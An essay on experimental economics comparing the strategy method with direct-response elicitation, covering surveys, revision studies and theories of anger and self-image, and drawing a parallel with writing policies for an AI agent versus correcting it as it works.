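# Deciding in advance or in the moment: what the strategy method debate teaches about instructing AI agents

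## Two ways to ask for a decision, two ways to instruct an agent

Experimental economists study decisions by having people play simple games for real money. In many of these games, one person moves first and a second person responds. Researchers commonly collect the response in one of two ways. They wait for the first move and then ask the second person what to do, or they ask beforehand for a response to every possible first move. People who use an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for someone with some freedom in how it does them, face a similar choice. They can write instructions before the agent starts or correct it as it works. The experiments may therefore help predict how the two ways of instructing an agent will differ.

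The ultimatum game is a simple way to illustrate the two methods. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, say 10 dollars. The other player, the responder, accepts or rejects. If she accepts, both receive the suggested shares, and if she rejects, both receive nothing. Suppose the proposer offers her 2 dollars. Under direct response, she sees the offer and makes one decision, to accept or reject it. Under the strategy method, she decides before she knows the offer. She receives a form with 11 rows, one for each whole-dollar offer from 0 to 10, and marks "accept" or "reject" in every row. The experimenter then looks up the row for 2 dollars and pays both players according to her answer.

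In direct response, which some papers call "direct elicitation", a participant sees what has happened and then makes the one choice required. In the strategy method, a participant who doesn't yet know what others did states a paid and binding choice for every contingency, meaning every case that could arise. To fill in the row for 2 dollars, the responder has to suppose that the offer is 2 dollars and work out what she would do. Economists call this contingent reasoning.

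According to standard game theory, the two methods should produce the same choices. The row for 2 dollars takes effect only if the offer is 2 dollars, so a responder who would reject that offer on seeing it should write "reject" in that row. The equivalence view is that people do behave this way, while the divergence view is that stating choices in advance systematically changes them. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, say that equivalence is usually doubted because a choice about a hypothetical case may be "too psychologically cold" to represent a choice in a natural setting. Chen and Schonger (2023), in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, add that the theoretical argument applies to a game with money payoffs, but participants may care about more than money. Experimental results conflict, and researchers were still testing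 the question in *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), with more than 8,000 participants.

### The other games

Three more games come up repeatedly in this research. In the trust game, the first mover receives some money and decides how much to pass to the responder. The experimenter increases that amount, often tripling it, and the responder decides how much to send back. The first mover gains from passing money only if the responder returns more than the first mover passed on.

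In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the sequential version, one player moves first, so under the strategy method the second player states what to do if the first cooperates and what to do if the first defects.

In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much of their own money to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and divides it equally among all members, so a contribution helps the group but costs the contributor more than she gets back. In one version that Brandts and Charness describe, groups have four members, and participants fill in a table with 21 rows, one for each average contribution the others might make. Researchers sometimes add a final stage in which players can punish others, meaning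 they pay to reduce someone else's earnings.

### Selten's procedure and the simpler version

The German economist Reinhard Selten introduced the strategy method in 1967, and participants in his procedure did much more than fill in a form with 11 rows. As Brandts and Charness recount, Selten wanted to improve on an older technique in which participants played by direct response and wrote down a reason for every choice. In his procedure, participants first played the game by direct response until they understood it well. Each then independently wrote a complete strategy, which they could discuss with the experimenters and change as the experiment went on. Selten hoped this would make participants think harder about their choices and show researchers the reasoning behind them.

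Selten, Mitzkewitz and Gerald Uhlich used the whole procedure in a later experiment, reprinted in Mitzkewitz's *Theories of Bounded and Unbounded Rationality in Games of Conflict and Coordination* (2018). They had 24 economics students in Bonn each play one of two competing firms that choose how much to produce in each of 20 periods. The students played this game up to three times against anonymous opponents, then wrote computer programs to play it for them. The programs competed in three tournaments, and the students had two or three weeks to revise them between tournaments.

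The students' programs earned more after practice and revision. The experimenters compared gross profits with what the two firms would earn if each made its best reply to the other's output. In the third round of live play, the students averaged 101 percent of this benchmark in one role and 107 percent in the other. Their first programs did worse, at 98 and 99.8 percent, and the experimenters suspected that the students had not yet learned to turn their feel for the game into code. By the last tournament, the programs averaged 105 and 111 percent. This is not good evidence that written strategies beat live play, because the students had also gained experience by then. The experimenters thought that live play might have produced similar results after a similar amount of practice.

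In *How to Play 3x3-Games*, Selten, Abbink and colleagues (2000) gave 36 students a harder task. Each student had to write one strategy that could play any two-player game with three possible actions per player and payoffs drawn at random from 0 to 99. There are far too many such games to list, so the students had to find general rules, which they drew as flow charts and the experimenters turned into programs. Students earned nothing from games their strategies did not cover. In the first of five tournaments, the strategies left 3.3 percent of choices unspecified. The share fell to 0.5 percent in the second and to zero in the fifth, after the students saw how many gaps they had left and revised their rules. In both of these experiments the students worked for grades, not money.

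Most researchers who use the strategy method today ask only for the list of choices. Mitzkewitz and Nagel (1993), in *Experimental Results on Ultimatum Games with Incomplete Information*, left out the practice phase because their games were simple. In one game, a die throw set the amount to divide, from 1 to 6 units, and only the proposer would learn the result. Before the throw, each responder marked "accept" or "reject" for each of the 13 possible offers, from 0 to 6 in steps of one half. The players did this for eight rounds, each time against a new opponent, and could change their answers between rounds.

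Some researchers shorten the form further by asking a responder only for the lowest offer she would accept, as Güth and Kocher (2013) describe in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*. Her answer gives the same information as the full list if she would also accept every higher offer. In the game with 13 offers, only 10 of 320 responder strategies departed from that pattern, according to the full text that Mitzkewitz reprints. But Güth and Kocher note that a few responders consistently reject offers of more than half, and a single minimum would hide those rejections.

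A related shortcut is possible in games with several moves. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, distinguish the full strategy method from a reduced one. In a centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to end the game or let it continue while the total payoff changes. Under the full method, a player states a choice for every one of her turns, including those she could not reach because she planned to stop earlier. Under the reduced method, she states only the turn at which she would stop. Both forms describe the same possible outcomes, but they present participants with different lists to fill in.

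### Why researchers want the extra answers

The strategy method's main practical attraction is that it supplies data about situations that seldom occur, such as low offers in the ultimatum game. Güth and Kocher report that proposers offer 40 to 50 percent of the money on average and that responders almost always accept such offers. Acceptance falls close to zero when offers drop below 20 percent. A researcher studying rejection therefore needs to know how people respond to low offers, but under direct response few responders receive one.

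The problem was more severe in a game that Charness and Rabin ran in Barcelona and Berkeley (*Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, 2002). The first mover could end the game at once, which gave both players 550 units, or pass the decision to the responder. The responder could then take 400 units for each player, or accept 375 for herself so that the first mover would receive 750. Passing was risky for the first mover and left the responder at least 150 units worse off.

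Only 5 of 66 first movers passed, so direct response would have given the researchers only 5 responder choices to study. They had 66 because they asked every responder to choose without knowing the first mover's decision. About 7 of the 66 responders gave up 25 units to raise the first mover's payoff. A random draw of 5 responders would include none of those 7 more than half the time, so a researcher using direct response could easily have concluded that nobody makes this sacrifice.

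Collecting more answers is useful only if they resemble the answers people would give when actually faced with the decision. Charness and Rabin did not believe the method was an important factor in their results, but they did not also run this game under direct response, so its results cannot show whether they were right.

### How it differs from a hypothetical question and from a commitment

Answers given under the strategy method can affect what participants are paid, unlike answers to a hypothetical question such as "What would you do if someone offered you 2 dollars?" Someone who answers a hypothetical question loses nothing by giving a flattering answer. Under the strategy method, a responder who writes "reject" next to 2 dollars and then receives that offer does not get the money. Critics who call the method hypothetical mean only that the participant has to imagine the situation.

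Payment can change what people choose. Charness and Rabin also asked students in Barcelona how they would behave in games they did not play for money, and some of the answers suggested a stronger wish to reduce differences in payoffs than the paid choices did. Economists usually insist on payment for reasons like this. In *Experimental methods* (2026), Gneezy thinks they have become too rigid about it, because incentives improve effort in some settings and do harm in others. He accepts that incentives sometimes reduce noise in the data.

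Still, payment under the strategy method can be a weak incentive. In Berkeley, a responder who chose the generous outcome gave up 25 cents only if the first mover had passed, which 14 percent did, and if a random draw then picked that decision for payment, which had a one in four chance. Her generosity therefore cost her less than one cent on average. If she had already known that the first mover had passed, the same choice would have cost her about six cents on average. A costly refusal would likewise be cheaper to choose in advance, for any contingency that participants think unlikely.

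The strategy method also differs from a commitment, which is a binding plan that the other side can see before it moves. Suppose the responder could show the proposer a signed form rejecting everything below 5 dollars. A proposer who believed her would offer 5, so she would have a reason to write down a tougher plan than she would want to carry out. Under the strategy method she has no such reason, because the proposer chooses without seeing her form. Charness and Rabin collected the first movers' decision sheets before the responders decided, so no responder could influence the first mover. In the experiment with 13 possible offers, the two groups sat in separate rooms, and the experimenters never showed anyone an opponent's complete strategy, even after the round ended.

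### The parallel with instructing an AI agent

In delegation, a human or AI agent, called the delegate, acts for a person or organisation, called the principal. For example, a shop owner might have an AI agent answer customers who ask for refunds. The owner could write a policy, which is a set of instructions, written in advance, for what to do in each contingency or how to decide. Under this policy, the agent might refund unopened goods in full within 30 days, refund half the price of opened goods, and refuse everything else. The owner writes the line about opened goods without a particular customer in mind, much as the responder fills in the row for 2 dollars before she has seen an offer.

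Alternatively, the owner could look at each reply before the agent sends it. This is an example of interactive correction, which means steering a delegate during its work by approving, editing, stopping or redirecting what it does. The owner knows who the customer is and what went wrong, and decides about that one case, much as a responder does under direct response.

The parallel between a policy and the strategy method has limits. A responder fills in 11 rows that cover every possible case, while customers will eventually send a request that the owner did not think of. The students who wrote rules for randomly generated games are a closer comparison in this respect, but they learned how many gaps they had left. An owner may never find out about a gap, because the AI agent may simply do what seems sensible. The experimenter also applies each row exactly as written, whereas the agent has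 to interpret the owner's words and decide, for instance, whether a box with a torn seal counts as opened.

The stakes may differ too. A responder's choice for an unlikely offer will probably never take effect, but an agent that serves thousands of customers will apply even a rarely needed instruction many times. The owner therefore has more reason to think carefully about each instruction, although it is unclear whether people do. If the owner publishes the policy, customers can adjust their requests to it, so it works partly as a commitment. The other player cannot see a plan made under the strategy method, so only a policy hidden from customers is in the same strategic position.

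A more important difference between interactive correction and direct response is that the shop owner reacts to the agent's proposal as well as the customer's request, while the responder in the ultimatum game reacts only to the offer. Suppose a customer wants to return opened headphones and the agent drafts a reply promising a full refund. An owner who would have chosen a half refund might let the draft pass because it seems reasonable enough or because changing it takes effort. If the agent had drafted a refusal, the same owner might have let that pass too, or might have found it rude and become more generous than usual. The final decision can therefore depend on the draft even when the customer and the owner's wishes stay the same. If corrections turn out to differ from policies, part of the difference may come from deciding with the real case in view, which the economic experiments examine,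 and part may come from having the agent's proposal to react to. Comparing the strategy method with direct response cannot detect the second part.

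## The case that advance choices match choices in the moment

The theoretical argument for the equivalence view is that a person who knows what she wants has no reason to plan one response and give another. For the responder in the ultimatum game, it goes like this:

1. She cares only about the outcome that she and the proposer actually reach.
2. Before the offer arrives, she can foresee what would follow from accepting or rejecting each possible offer, and she knows which result she would prefer.
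3. She ranks the results in the same way whether she is imagining an offer or looking at it.
4. Therefore, what she writes in each row of the form is what she would do if that offer came.

Suppose she thinks there is a 70 percent chance of an offer of 5 dollars and a 30 percent chance of an offer of 2 dollars. Before she learns the offer, her completed form is worth

0.7 × (value of her answer to 5 dollars) + 0.3 × (value of her answer to 2 dollars).

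If she changes her answer to 2 dollars, only the second term changes. She does best by picking the better response in each row, whatever the probabilities are, and she would make the same comparison under direct response.

If she is certain that an offer won't come, its probability is zero, and the calculation gives her no reason to fill in that row carefully. To rule out careless answers, game theorists assume that she avoids weakly dominated strategies, which are plans that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. Chen and Schonger point out in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method I* that the equivalence result relies on this assumption.

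### What the theory proves

Hu and colleagues trace the formal argument to Thompson, who in 1952 called two games strategically equivalent if they have the same reduced normal form. This is a table of the payoffs from every combination of the players' plans, with plans that always lead to the same result merged into one. The ultimatum game has the same table under both methods, so it also has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes, which are the outcomes when no player could do better by changing only their own plan. In 1986 Kohlberg and Mertens argued that a good theory of games should always treat strategically equivalent games alike. Economists often use this general principle to justify the strategy method, but Selten, who invented the method, rejected the principle. He and Harsanyi wrote in 1988 that they thought the solution of a game has to depend on the order of moves.

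Threats show why the order of moves could matter. Suppose a responder who cares only about money plans to reject everything below 5 dollars, and the proposer expects this and offers 5. Neither can gain by changing plans, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The responder's plan to reject 2 dollars costs her nothing because nobody offers her 2 dollars. If someone did, she would take the money. In theory, both methods allow the same set of equilibria, but people won't necessarily end up in the same one under both.

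The assumption that only the final outcome matters is also stronger than it may seem. Chen and Schonger illustrate this with a game in which a proposer offers either 10 or 25 out of 50. Suppose the responder gets satisfaction worth 5 to him from not being a person who accepts an unfair offer. If he is offered 10, he accepts, because 10 is more than 5.

Now suppose he fills in a form beforehand and thinks there is a 20 percent chance of the low offer. A plan to accept both offers is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 25 = 22. A plan to refuse the low offer is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (25 + 5) = 25, so he writes "reject". The added 5 is the satisfaction he gets from his refusal even when the offer is fair and the refusal never takes effect. In this example, he plans to refuse the low offer whenever he thinks its chance is below one half, although he would always accept it in the moment.

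Chen and Schonger conclude that the two methods are equivalent if both give players the same payoffs in everything they care about, apart from a change of scale or starting point. We need experiments to find out whether feelings like this responder's are common or strong enough to change results.

### The 2011 survey

Brandts and Charness collected 29 comparisons of the two methods. They classed 16 as finding no difference, 9 as mixed and 4 as finding a difference.

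In some of the studies that found no significant difference, the two methods gave very similar results. In an experiment by Falk and Kosfeld, one player chose how much to provide for another, who could first impose a minimum. Without a minimum, players provided 23.6 units on average under direct response and 23.0 under the strategy method. With a minimum, they provided 19.6 and 17.5. Neither difference was significant. Cason and Mui had people divide 40 dollars after learning how someone else had divided the same sum, or state in advance how they would respond to each of 21 possible divisions. They found no significant difference in the averages or the distributions.

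A typical mixed result came from Kübler and Müller's experiment, in which participants played firms that set prices one after the other. When participants met a new opponent in each round, prices were similar under the strategy method and direct response. When they kept the same opponent, average prices were about 23 percent lower under direct response.

Brandts and Charness tested whether chance could explain why 16 studies found no difference and 4 found one. If studies were equally likely to find a difference or not, a split this uneven would be rare (p = 0.007). It remains unlikely when the nine mixed results are divided evenly between the two sides (p = 0.026). An even chance is an odd benchmark, though. If the two methods were equivalent and each study ran one test at the usual 5 percent threshold, one or two of the 29 would find a difference by accident. Four did, and the nine mixed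 studies found some sign of one. But many of the studies ran several tests, which makes accidental findings more likely, so the four are not strong evidence of a general difference. The count mainly shows that most games do not produce a large difference.

The survey also treats all 29 comparisons alike, though they vary in quality. At least two of the 16 null results come from comparing separate experiments. Mitzkewitz and Nagel's ultimatum games, for example, had six possible amounts to divide, while the direct-response experiments that Rapoport and his colleagues compared with them had 101. Rapoport's group warned that this difference made the comparison problematic.

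### Where the differences appeared

If emotions in the moment cause the differences, they should be concentrated in games that provoke feelings. Brandts and Charness judged that 22 of the comparisons involved emotions. These included all 4 clear differences, 6 mixed results and 12 results with no difference. The other 7 comparisons, which involved tasks such as auctions and insurance, included 3 mixed results and 4 with no difference. The two groups do not differ significantly.

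Chen and Schonger read much the same literature less favourably. In their view, the methods tend to diverge in simple games with moral content, while complex games about firms or markets show no difference or mixed results. Their list of moral games includes 18 of the survey's comparisons, which the survey classifies as 4 that found a difference, 6 with mixed results and 8 that found no difference. Their list of economic games includes another 10, of which 7 found no difference and 3 were mixed. All four clear differences come from moral games, and two of them involve punishment. But even among the moral games, twice as many comparisons found no difference as found a clear one.

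Experience may also affect whether the two methods give different results. Among the 15 comparisons in which people played only once, 3 found a difference, 5 were mixed and 7 found none. Among the 14 with repeated play, 1 found a difference, 4 were mixed and 9 found none. This pattern is not statistically significant, and Brandts and Charness only suggest that differences shrink as people get used to the task. That would fit Selten's original procedure, in which participants played the game before writing a strategy. But in the one repeated game with a clear difference, studied by Murphy, Rapoport and Parco, practice had not removed the gap, and people cooperated more under direct response in the last 30 rounds of a long session.

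Even when the two methods produce different levels of a behaviour, they can agree on how it changes between conditions. Experimenters often want to measure this change, called a treatment effect, by altering one feature of a game. Brandts and Charness knew of no treatment effect that researchers had found with the strategy method but not with direct response. They did know of a reverse case, in which Güth, Huck and Müller found, only under direct response, that responders' willingness to reject an unfair split depended on which other splits the proposer could have chosen. Brandts and Charness therefore suggested that the strategy method might give a lower bound on treatment effects, meaning that the effects it finds should be real but it might miss others.

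If the strategy method gives a lower bound on treatment effects, researchers could trust positive results from this cheaper method. However, the evidence for the lower bound comes from the few studies that tested the same treatment both ways. Chen and Schonger report that in their own later experiments the direction of an effect could differ between the methods, which contradicts the lower bound.

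### When people could revise their plans

Some researchers tested whether the same person makes the same choice in advance and in the moment. They asked each person to plan for several cases, let one of those cases arise, and then let the person change their choice. If people's preferences change when a case becomes real, we would expect them to change their choices often.

*Do Wealth Differences Affect Fairness Considerations?* (Armantier, 2006) used an ultimatum game in which players began with large and very unequal sums. Each responder stated the lowest offer she would accept, saw the actual offer and could then revise her answer. A computer allowed a revision only half the time, so she had a reason to take her first answer seriously. According to the survey, which cites an earlier version of the paper, responders revised 5.9 percent of the time over 60 rounds.

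The revision rate fell over time. Responders made 51.6 percent of their revisions in the first 10 rounds. If each round had the same number of decisions, they revised about 18 percent of their plans in those rounds and only about 3 percent afterwards. The overall average also includes many easy cases, since a responder who receives more than her minimum has little reason to reconsider. Revisions were most frequent when the offer fell just short of the minimum, where she had the most reason to give way.

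Fong, Huang and Offerman ran a one-shot trust game in which the first mover could keep a coupon or pass it to the responder. The responder planned how much to send back in each of three cases, learned which case had occurred, and could then change her decision for a fee of 4 percent of her starting money. Only 12 of 80 responders (15 percent) did so. Half of them increased the amount and half reduced it, so there was no sign that the real situation made people systematically kinder or harsher. The researchers also noted that people make inconsistent choices at least this often anyway, 15 to 25 percent of the time by Harless and Camerer's estimate. The fee may have discouraged people who wanted only a small change.

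In Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre's *Does risk aversion or attraction depend on income?* (1999), 21 students in Barcelona decided whether to insure each of seven amounts of money, from about $3.50 to $103. Each student would then receive one amount at random and have a 20 percent chance of losing it. Insurance cost 20 percent of the amount, so the price equaled the expected loss. After the draw, the experimenter unexpectedly let each student change the decision, and one did. He had planned to insure only the three highest amounts, but he drew the fourth highest and insured it. Across this study and a later one by the same researchers, 2 of 63 people changed their minds.

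This is weaker support for equivalence than it looks. Ten of the 21 students had chosen to insure every amount, and nearly all had insured the larger ones, so few faced a close decision. No other person had treated them well or badly, so they also had little reason to change their minds. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre said only that one reversal was too little to cast doubt on advance decisions in general.

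*Decisions and strategies in a sequential search experiment* (Sonnemans, 1998) compared people's decisions with those of strategies they had written. Each participant had an item to sell to a computer and could pay for additional bids before accepting the highest one. After a lot of practice, 31 participants played 20 periods for money. In each period they first decided by hand when to stop, and then their written strategy ran on the same sequence of bids. A random draw determined which result counted. The survey reports that the decisions matched in 91.8 percent of cases. Participants could change their strategies after every period, but 20 never did, and 7 changed only the numbers in their rules.

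The task probably helped, because a good rule for selling an item can be as short as "stop once a bid reaches a certain level", and the participants had practised both searching and writing rules. In Reisen, Hoffrage and Mast's *Identifying decision strategies in a consumer choice situation* (2008), people repeatedly chose one of four mobile phones and then wrote down their strategy so that it could choose for them. The written strategies matched 73 percent of the actual choices in one experiment and 67 percent in another, compared with the 25 percent expected from random picks. A phone has many features to weigh, and these people wrote their strategies after choosing, so they were trying to describe what they had already done.

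In another study from the survey, Hommes and colleagues had students write strategies for forecasting prices, then had them make forecasts in person. The two sets of forecasts were closely related, with an average correlation of 0.85, although two sets can be highly correlated even if one is always higher.

Offerman, Potters and Verbon asked people for both a strategy and an actual choice in a game about cooperation between generations. Without advice, 3 of 31 choices departed from the person's strategy. Among participants who received advice to cooperate until someone failed to and then stop, 8 of 30 choices departed from the person's strategy. Typically, someone had adopted the recommended rule but cooperated when it required defection. The samples are too small to rule out chance, but the result suggests that people may find it harder to follow a strict rule they took from someone else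 than one they worked out themselves.

### Sticking to a plan for the sake of consistency

A person who leaves her plan unchanged may still prefer it, or she may not want to contradict herself. Brandts and Charness raise this problem in discussing the insurance study, and credit an anonymous reviewer with a broader warning about designs that allow revision. People may anchor on their first answer, which would make the two methods look too similar. They may also take the first answer less seriously because they can change it, which could make the methods look too different. Six of the 29 comparisons allowed revision. Five of these are among the 16 null results, and the sixth is the mixed result from Offerman and colleagues.

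A shop owner with a written refund policy is in a similar position when checking what it implies for a real customer. Even if the owner rarely departs from the policy, someone without one might have decided differently.

The problem can arise even without revision if the same people use both methods. Hu and colleagues describe an early centipede experiment in which participants played a game under one method and then immediately played it again under the other. The experimenters, Kawagoe and Takizawa, found no difference, but Hu and colleagues suspect that people may simply have repeated their choices. The same doubt applies to *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta, 2025), in which groups of five played a sequential prisoner's dilemma and some players did not know their place in the order. Cooperation rates did not differ significantly between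 the methods, but the same participants used both.

Defenders of equivalence have a good reply in Hu and colleagues' own centipede experiment. Its participants also used every method, but they played six different games in random order, which made it harder to copy earlier answers. When participants stated only the turn at which they would stop, they let the games run longer than under direct response. When they stated a choice for every turn, their choices did not differ significantly from direct response in five of the six games. A general wish to be consistent cannot easily explain this result, because the same people behaved differently when they stated only a stopping turn.

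Brosig, Weimann and Yang proposed another reason why some studies find no difference between advance choices and choices in the moment. In Brandts and Charness's own experiment with a prisoner's dilemma and a similar game, published in 2000, each person played both as first mover and as responder. Brosig and her colleagues thought that playing both roles might make people reflect more and so react less emotionally. However, the evidence on playing both roles is inconsistent. When Charness and Rabin repeated many of their games with each person in only one role, none of the 18 available comparisons showed a significant change.

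### Equal averages and different people

Two groups can have the same average even though the people in them behave differently. In market-entry games, for example, each player decides whether to enter a market with a known capacity, and entering pays less as more people enter. Sundali, Rapoport and Seale (1995), in *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players*, ran these games under direct response with groups of 20. The number of entrants quickly settled into a coordinated pattern, although individuals followed very different policies. Rapoport, Seale and colleagues (1998), in *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games*, found that these individual differences did not shrink with practice.

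Seale and Rapoport (2000), in *Elicitation of Strategy Profiles in Large Group Coordination Games*, then used the strategy method, asking each participant to state in advance whether they would enter at each of a range of capacities. The total number of entrants matched that in the earlier experiments, and only 1 of 30 tests found a significant difference, about what chance would produce. But individual plans varied widely. About half of the 60 participants moved slowly towards a cutoff rule, such as entering only when capacity is above a certain level, and more than a quarter had patterns the researchers could not classify. According to the survey, how clearly individuals followed a cutoff differed between the methods.

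The payoffs help explain how the totals could still match. When too many people enter, entering becomes a bad choice and some of them stay out the next time. The total therefore tends towards the market's capacity, regardless of who enters. This makes a matching total weak evidence that the two methods produce the same individual choices, and it cannot show whether a particular person's written plan matches what that person would do.

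Other studies did compare individuals, and their results are more favourable to equivalence. Fischbacher and Gächter had the same people state conditional contributions to a public good and make actual contributions in 10 periods. Most people contributed within 2 tokens of their stated plan in at least 7 of those periods. Rapoport and Fuller had people bid in 25 rounds of trading and then list a bid for each of 25 possible values. Each person's listed bids were closely related to their actual bids, but the listed bids rose more consistently with the value of the item to that person.

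### Small samples and missing studies

A study that finds no significant difference between the two methods has not shown that they produce the same choices. In a trust game that Meidinger and colleagues ran, 8 of 19 responders cooperated under direct response and 5 of 19 under the strategy method. That gap of 16 percentage points is not statistically significant, but with so few people, the data are compatible with both no difference and a very large one. Many of the survey's comparisons were small compared with the 2026 experiment, which had more than 8,000 participants, and could easily have missed a modest effect. To support a claim of equivalence properly, researchers would have to specify in advance the largest difference they would treat as negligible, then show that the true difference is smaller.

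Selective publication could push the count either way. Brandts and Charness thought that a difference might be easier to publish for researchers who set out to compare the methods, and a null result easier for those who ran a second method only to check their main result. They did not have enough information to tell which tendency was stronger. They included unpublished work, which reduces the problem. At least 5 of the 16 null results came from manuscripts they listed as working papers.

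They also claimed, fairly modestly, that their survey should dispel the impression that the strategy method "inevitably" gives different results, and the evidence supports that. It is harder to judge how much disagreement between a plan and a later choice counts against equivalence, because people do not always make the same choice twice even under the same method. If Sonnemans's participants had searched through the same bids by hand twice, they might also have made the same choices only about 92 percent of the time. Having the same people repeat direct response would supply a benchmark, but most of the plan-revision studies did not do this.

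## The case that deciding in advance changes the choice

Supporters of the divergence view give reasons to doubt each assumption behind the equivalence argument. Anger or gratitude may appear only once an offer is real, so a responder may rank the results differently when she is only imagining the offer. A written answer may matter to her even if the case it covers never arises. In games with several moves, the list of plans on the form may change what players expect their choices to lead to.

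### Feelings that arrive with the offer

Economists often call direct response "hot" and the strategy method "cold", as Brandts and Charness did in their 2000 experiment. That experiment found no difference in behaviour between the two methods. Other researchers did find differences, and the labels suggest the most familiar explanation, which is that a real offer provokes feelings that an imagined one doesn't.

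Alvin Roth made a related but more formal point in a 1995 footnote that Chen and Schonger quote. He wrote that when players state their strategies simultaneously, the game has no subgames, which are the later stages where a player sees what has happened and then chooses. Roth was writing about game theory's predictions, but the missing stage is also when a responder would get angry.

Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith turned this idea into a theory of anger in 2019. In their theory, people become frustrated when they get less than they expected, and frustration makes them willing to pay to hurt someone else. Suppose a proposer can either choose a default split that gives the responder 5 dollars or make a greedy offer of 2 dollars, which the responder can reject. If the responder thought the default was 90 percent likely, she expected 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.70 dollars, and the greedy offer leaves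 her 2.70 short. If she thought the greedy offer was 90 percent likely, she expected only 2.30 dollars, and the offer leaves her 0.30 short. The same offer should therefore make her angrier when she thought it was unlikely.

Aina, Battigalli and Gamba (2020), in *Frustration and anger in the Ultimatum Game*, tested the theory in a game of this kind. Some responders saw the greedy offer before they answered, and others answered in advance. The experimenters also varied how much the default paid the responder, because a better default should raise her expectations. In the theory, people can be frustrated only by events they observe, so the experimenters predicted more rejections under direct response. They also predicted that a better default would increase rejections under direct response and have no effect under the strategy method.

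Responders did reject the greedy offer more often under direct response, and those who had expected the default more strongly were more inclined to reject. But the better default made no significant difference under either method. This counts against the theory, although the prediction also assumed that responders offered the better default would be at least as optimistic about getting it. The link between expectations and rejection is only a correlation, and people who expect fair treatment may also dislike unfairness more.

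Other researchers have tried to change how angry responders are without using the strategy method. According to Aina and colleagues, two experiments found that responders accepted more low offers when they had to wait before answering, and another found that they rejected more offers when they had to answer quickly. Xiao and Houser found that responders rejected fewer greedy offers when they could write to the proposer about their feelings. These results fit the anger explanation, but the timing results could also reflect how long people had to think. The message result is harder to explain that way, because writing to the proposer doesn't obviously help anyone calculate.

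Imagining a case may also change which of its features people notice. Chen and Schonger mention construal theory, the psychological theory that people think about distant events more abstractly than near ones. Someone planning a holiday a year ahead thinks about relaxation, while someone leaving next week thinks about restaurant reservations. A responder filling in a form might likewise think about fairness in general, and think about the 2 dollars only when she could actually have them. If so, her choice could change even if she never gets angry.

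### Answers that matter even when nobody uses them

Chen and Schonger's own explanation applies regardless of what people feel in the moment. They distinguish the game in money, which the experimenter designs, from the game in utilities, which the participants play. Utility here means everything that makes an outcome better or worse for someone, including money, revenge, kindness and self-respect. The experimenter knows how much money each outcome pays but can't see how much the players value that outcome.

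The two methods are equivalent when the game's payoffs are counted in money. Chen and Schonger base their analysis on a theorem from Rochet (1981) and Moulin (1986) about games in which players see every earlier move. Rochet and Moulin showed that two ways of solving such a game lead to the same payoffs, provided that whenever one player is indifferent between two endings, all the players are. One way is to start at the last move, find the best choice there and work backwards, which resembles direct response. The other is to write every plan in a table and repeatedly delete the weakly dominated ones, which resembles the strategy method.

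The theorem applies to the game people actually play only if the numbers in it are their utilities. Under direct response, "the proposer made a fair offer and she accepted" is a single ending. Under the strategy method, the responder can reach it with a form that also accepts unfair offers or with a form that rejects them. Both forms earn her the same money, but she may not feel the same about them. In symbols, Chen and Schonger's condition for equivalence is that, for each player and every combination of plans,

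utility under the strategy method = α + β × (utility of the resulting outcome under direct response),

where α and β are constants for that player and β is positive. This means that two forms leading to the same outcome must be worth the same to her. People who care about other people's payoffs can still satisfy this condition. A responder who dislikes inequality, for instance, may reject low offers, but she should do so under both methods as long as she cares only about how much each person ends up with.

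In one of Chen and Schonger's examples, a proposer dividing 4 dollars can offer the responder either 2 dollars or 1 dollar. Suppose accepting 1 dollar would hurt the responder's pride, and she would pay 50 cents to avoid that. If her pride suffers only when she actually takes the dollar, she accepts it under either method, because she still comes out 50 cents ahead. Now suppose her pride also suffers when she writes on a form that she would accept 1 dollar. If the proposer then offers 2 dollars, the outcome is worth 1.50 dollars to her if she wrote that she would accept either offer, and 2 dollars if she wrote that she would refuse 1 dollar. A proposer who expects her to refuse 1 dollar will offer 2 dollars, and neither player can then gain by changing plans.

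Game theorists can rule out an ordinary empty threat because it is weakly dominated. They can't rule out her plan to refuse an unfair offer this way, because when the offer is fair, that plan is worth more to her than a plan to accept. An unfair offer followed by acceptance is also still an equilibrium, so we can't tell from the theory which result to expect. If she were instead proud of planning to accept unfair offers, the method would make no difference, because she would accept them anyway.

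The probability of the low offer also matters, as in the earlier example with offers of 10 and 25. Suppose a responder has a 10 percent chance of being offered 2 dollars. Planning to refuse costs her 0.1 × 2 = 0.20 dollars on average. If thinking of herself as someone who refuses such offers is worth 0.50 dollars to her, refusal is the better plan. Once she receives the offer, refusing costs the full 2 dollars for the same 0.50 dollars of self-respect, so she accepts. Here she plans to refuse whenever the chance of the offer is below 0.50 ÷ 2, or 25 percent.

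This explanation works only if she gets the full 0.50-dollar benefit from writing "reject", whether or not the offer comes. If she feels proud only when she actually refuses, the benefit is worth 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05 dollars in advance, which is less than the expected cost, so she accepts under both methods. Chen and Schonger note this condition. It seems plausible for someone who thinks of refusal as a duty, but less so for someone who wants to teach greedy proposers a lesson, because a refusal that never takes effect teaches them nothing.

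Anger can reverse the result for the same person. Suppose the low offer now has a 50 percent chance, and receiving it would make her so angry that the satisfaction of refusing would be worth an extra 3 dollars to her. She is calm when she fills in the form, and values that satisfaction at only 0.50 dollars. Planning to refuse is worth 0.50 dollars in self-respect plus 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25 dollars in imagined satisfaction. The total of 0.75 dollars is less than the expected cost of 1 dollar, so she writes "accept". When the offer arrives, refusing is worth 3.50 dollars and costs 2, so she refuses.

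| Chance of the low offer | Extra value of refusing when angry | Net value of refusing, in advance | Net value of refusing, in the moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | none | 0.30: she refuses | −1.50: she accepts |
| 50 percent | 3 dollars, imagined as 0.50 | −0.25: she accepts | 1.50: she refuses |
| 10 percent | 3 dollars, imagined as 0.50 | 0.35: she refuses | 1.50: she refuses |

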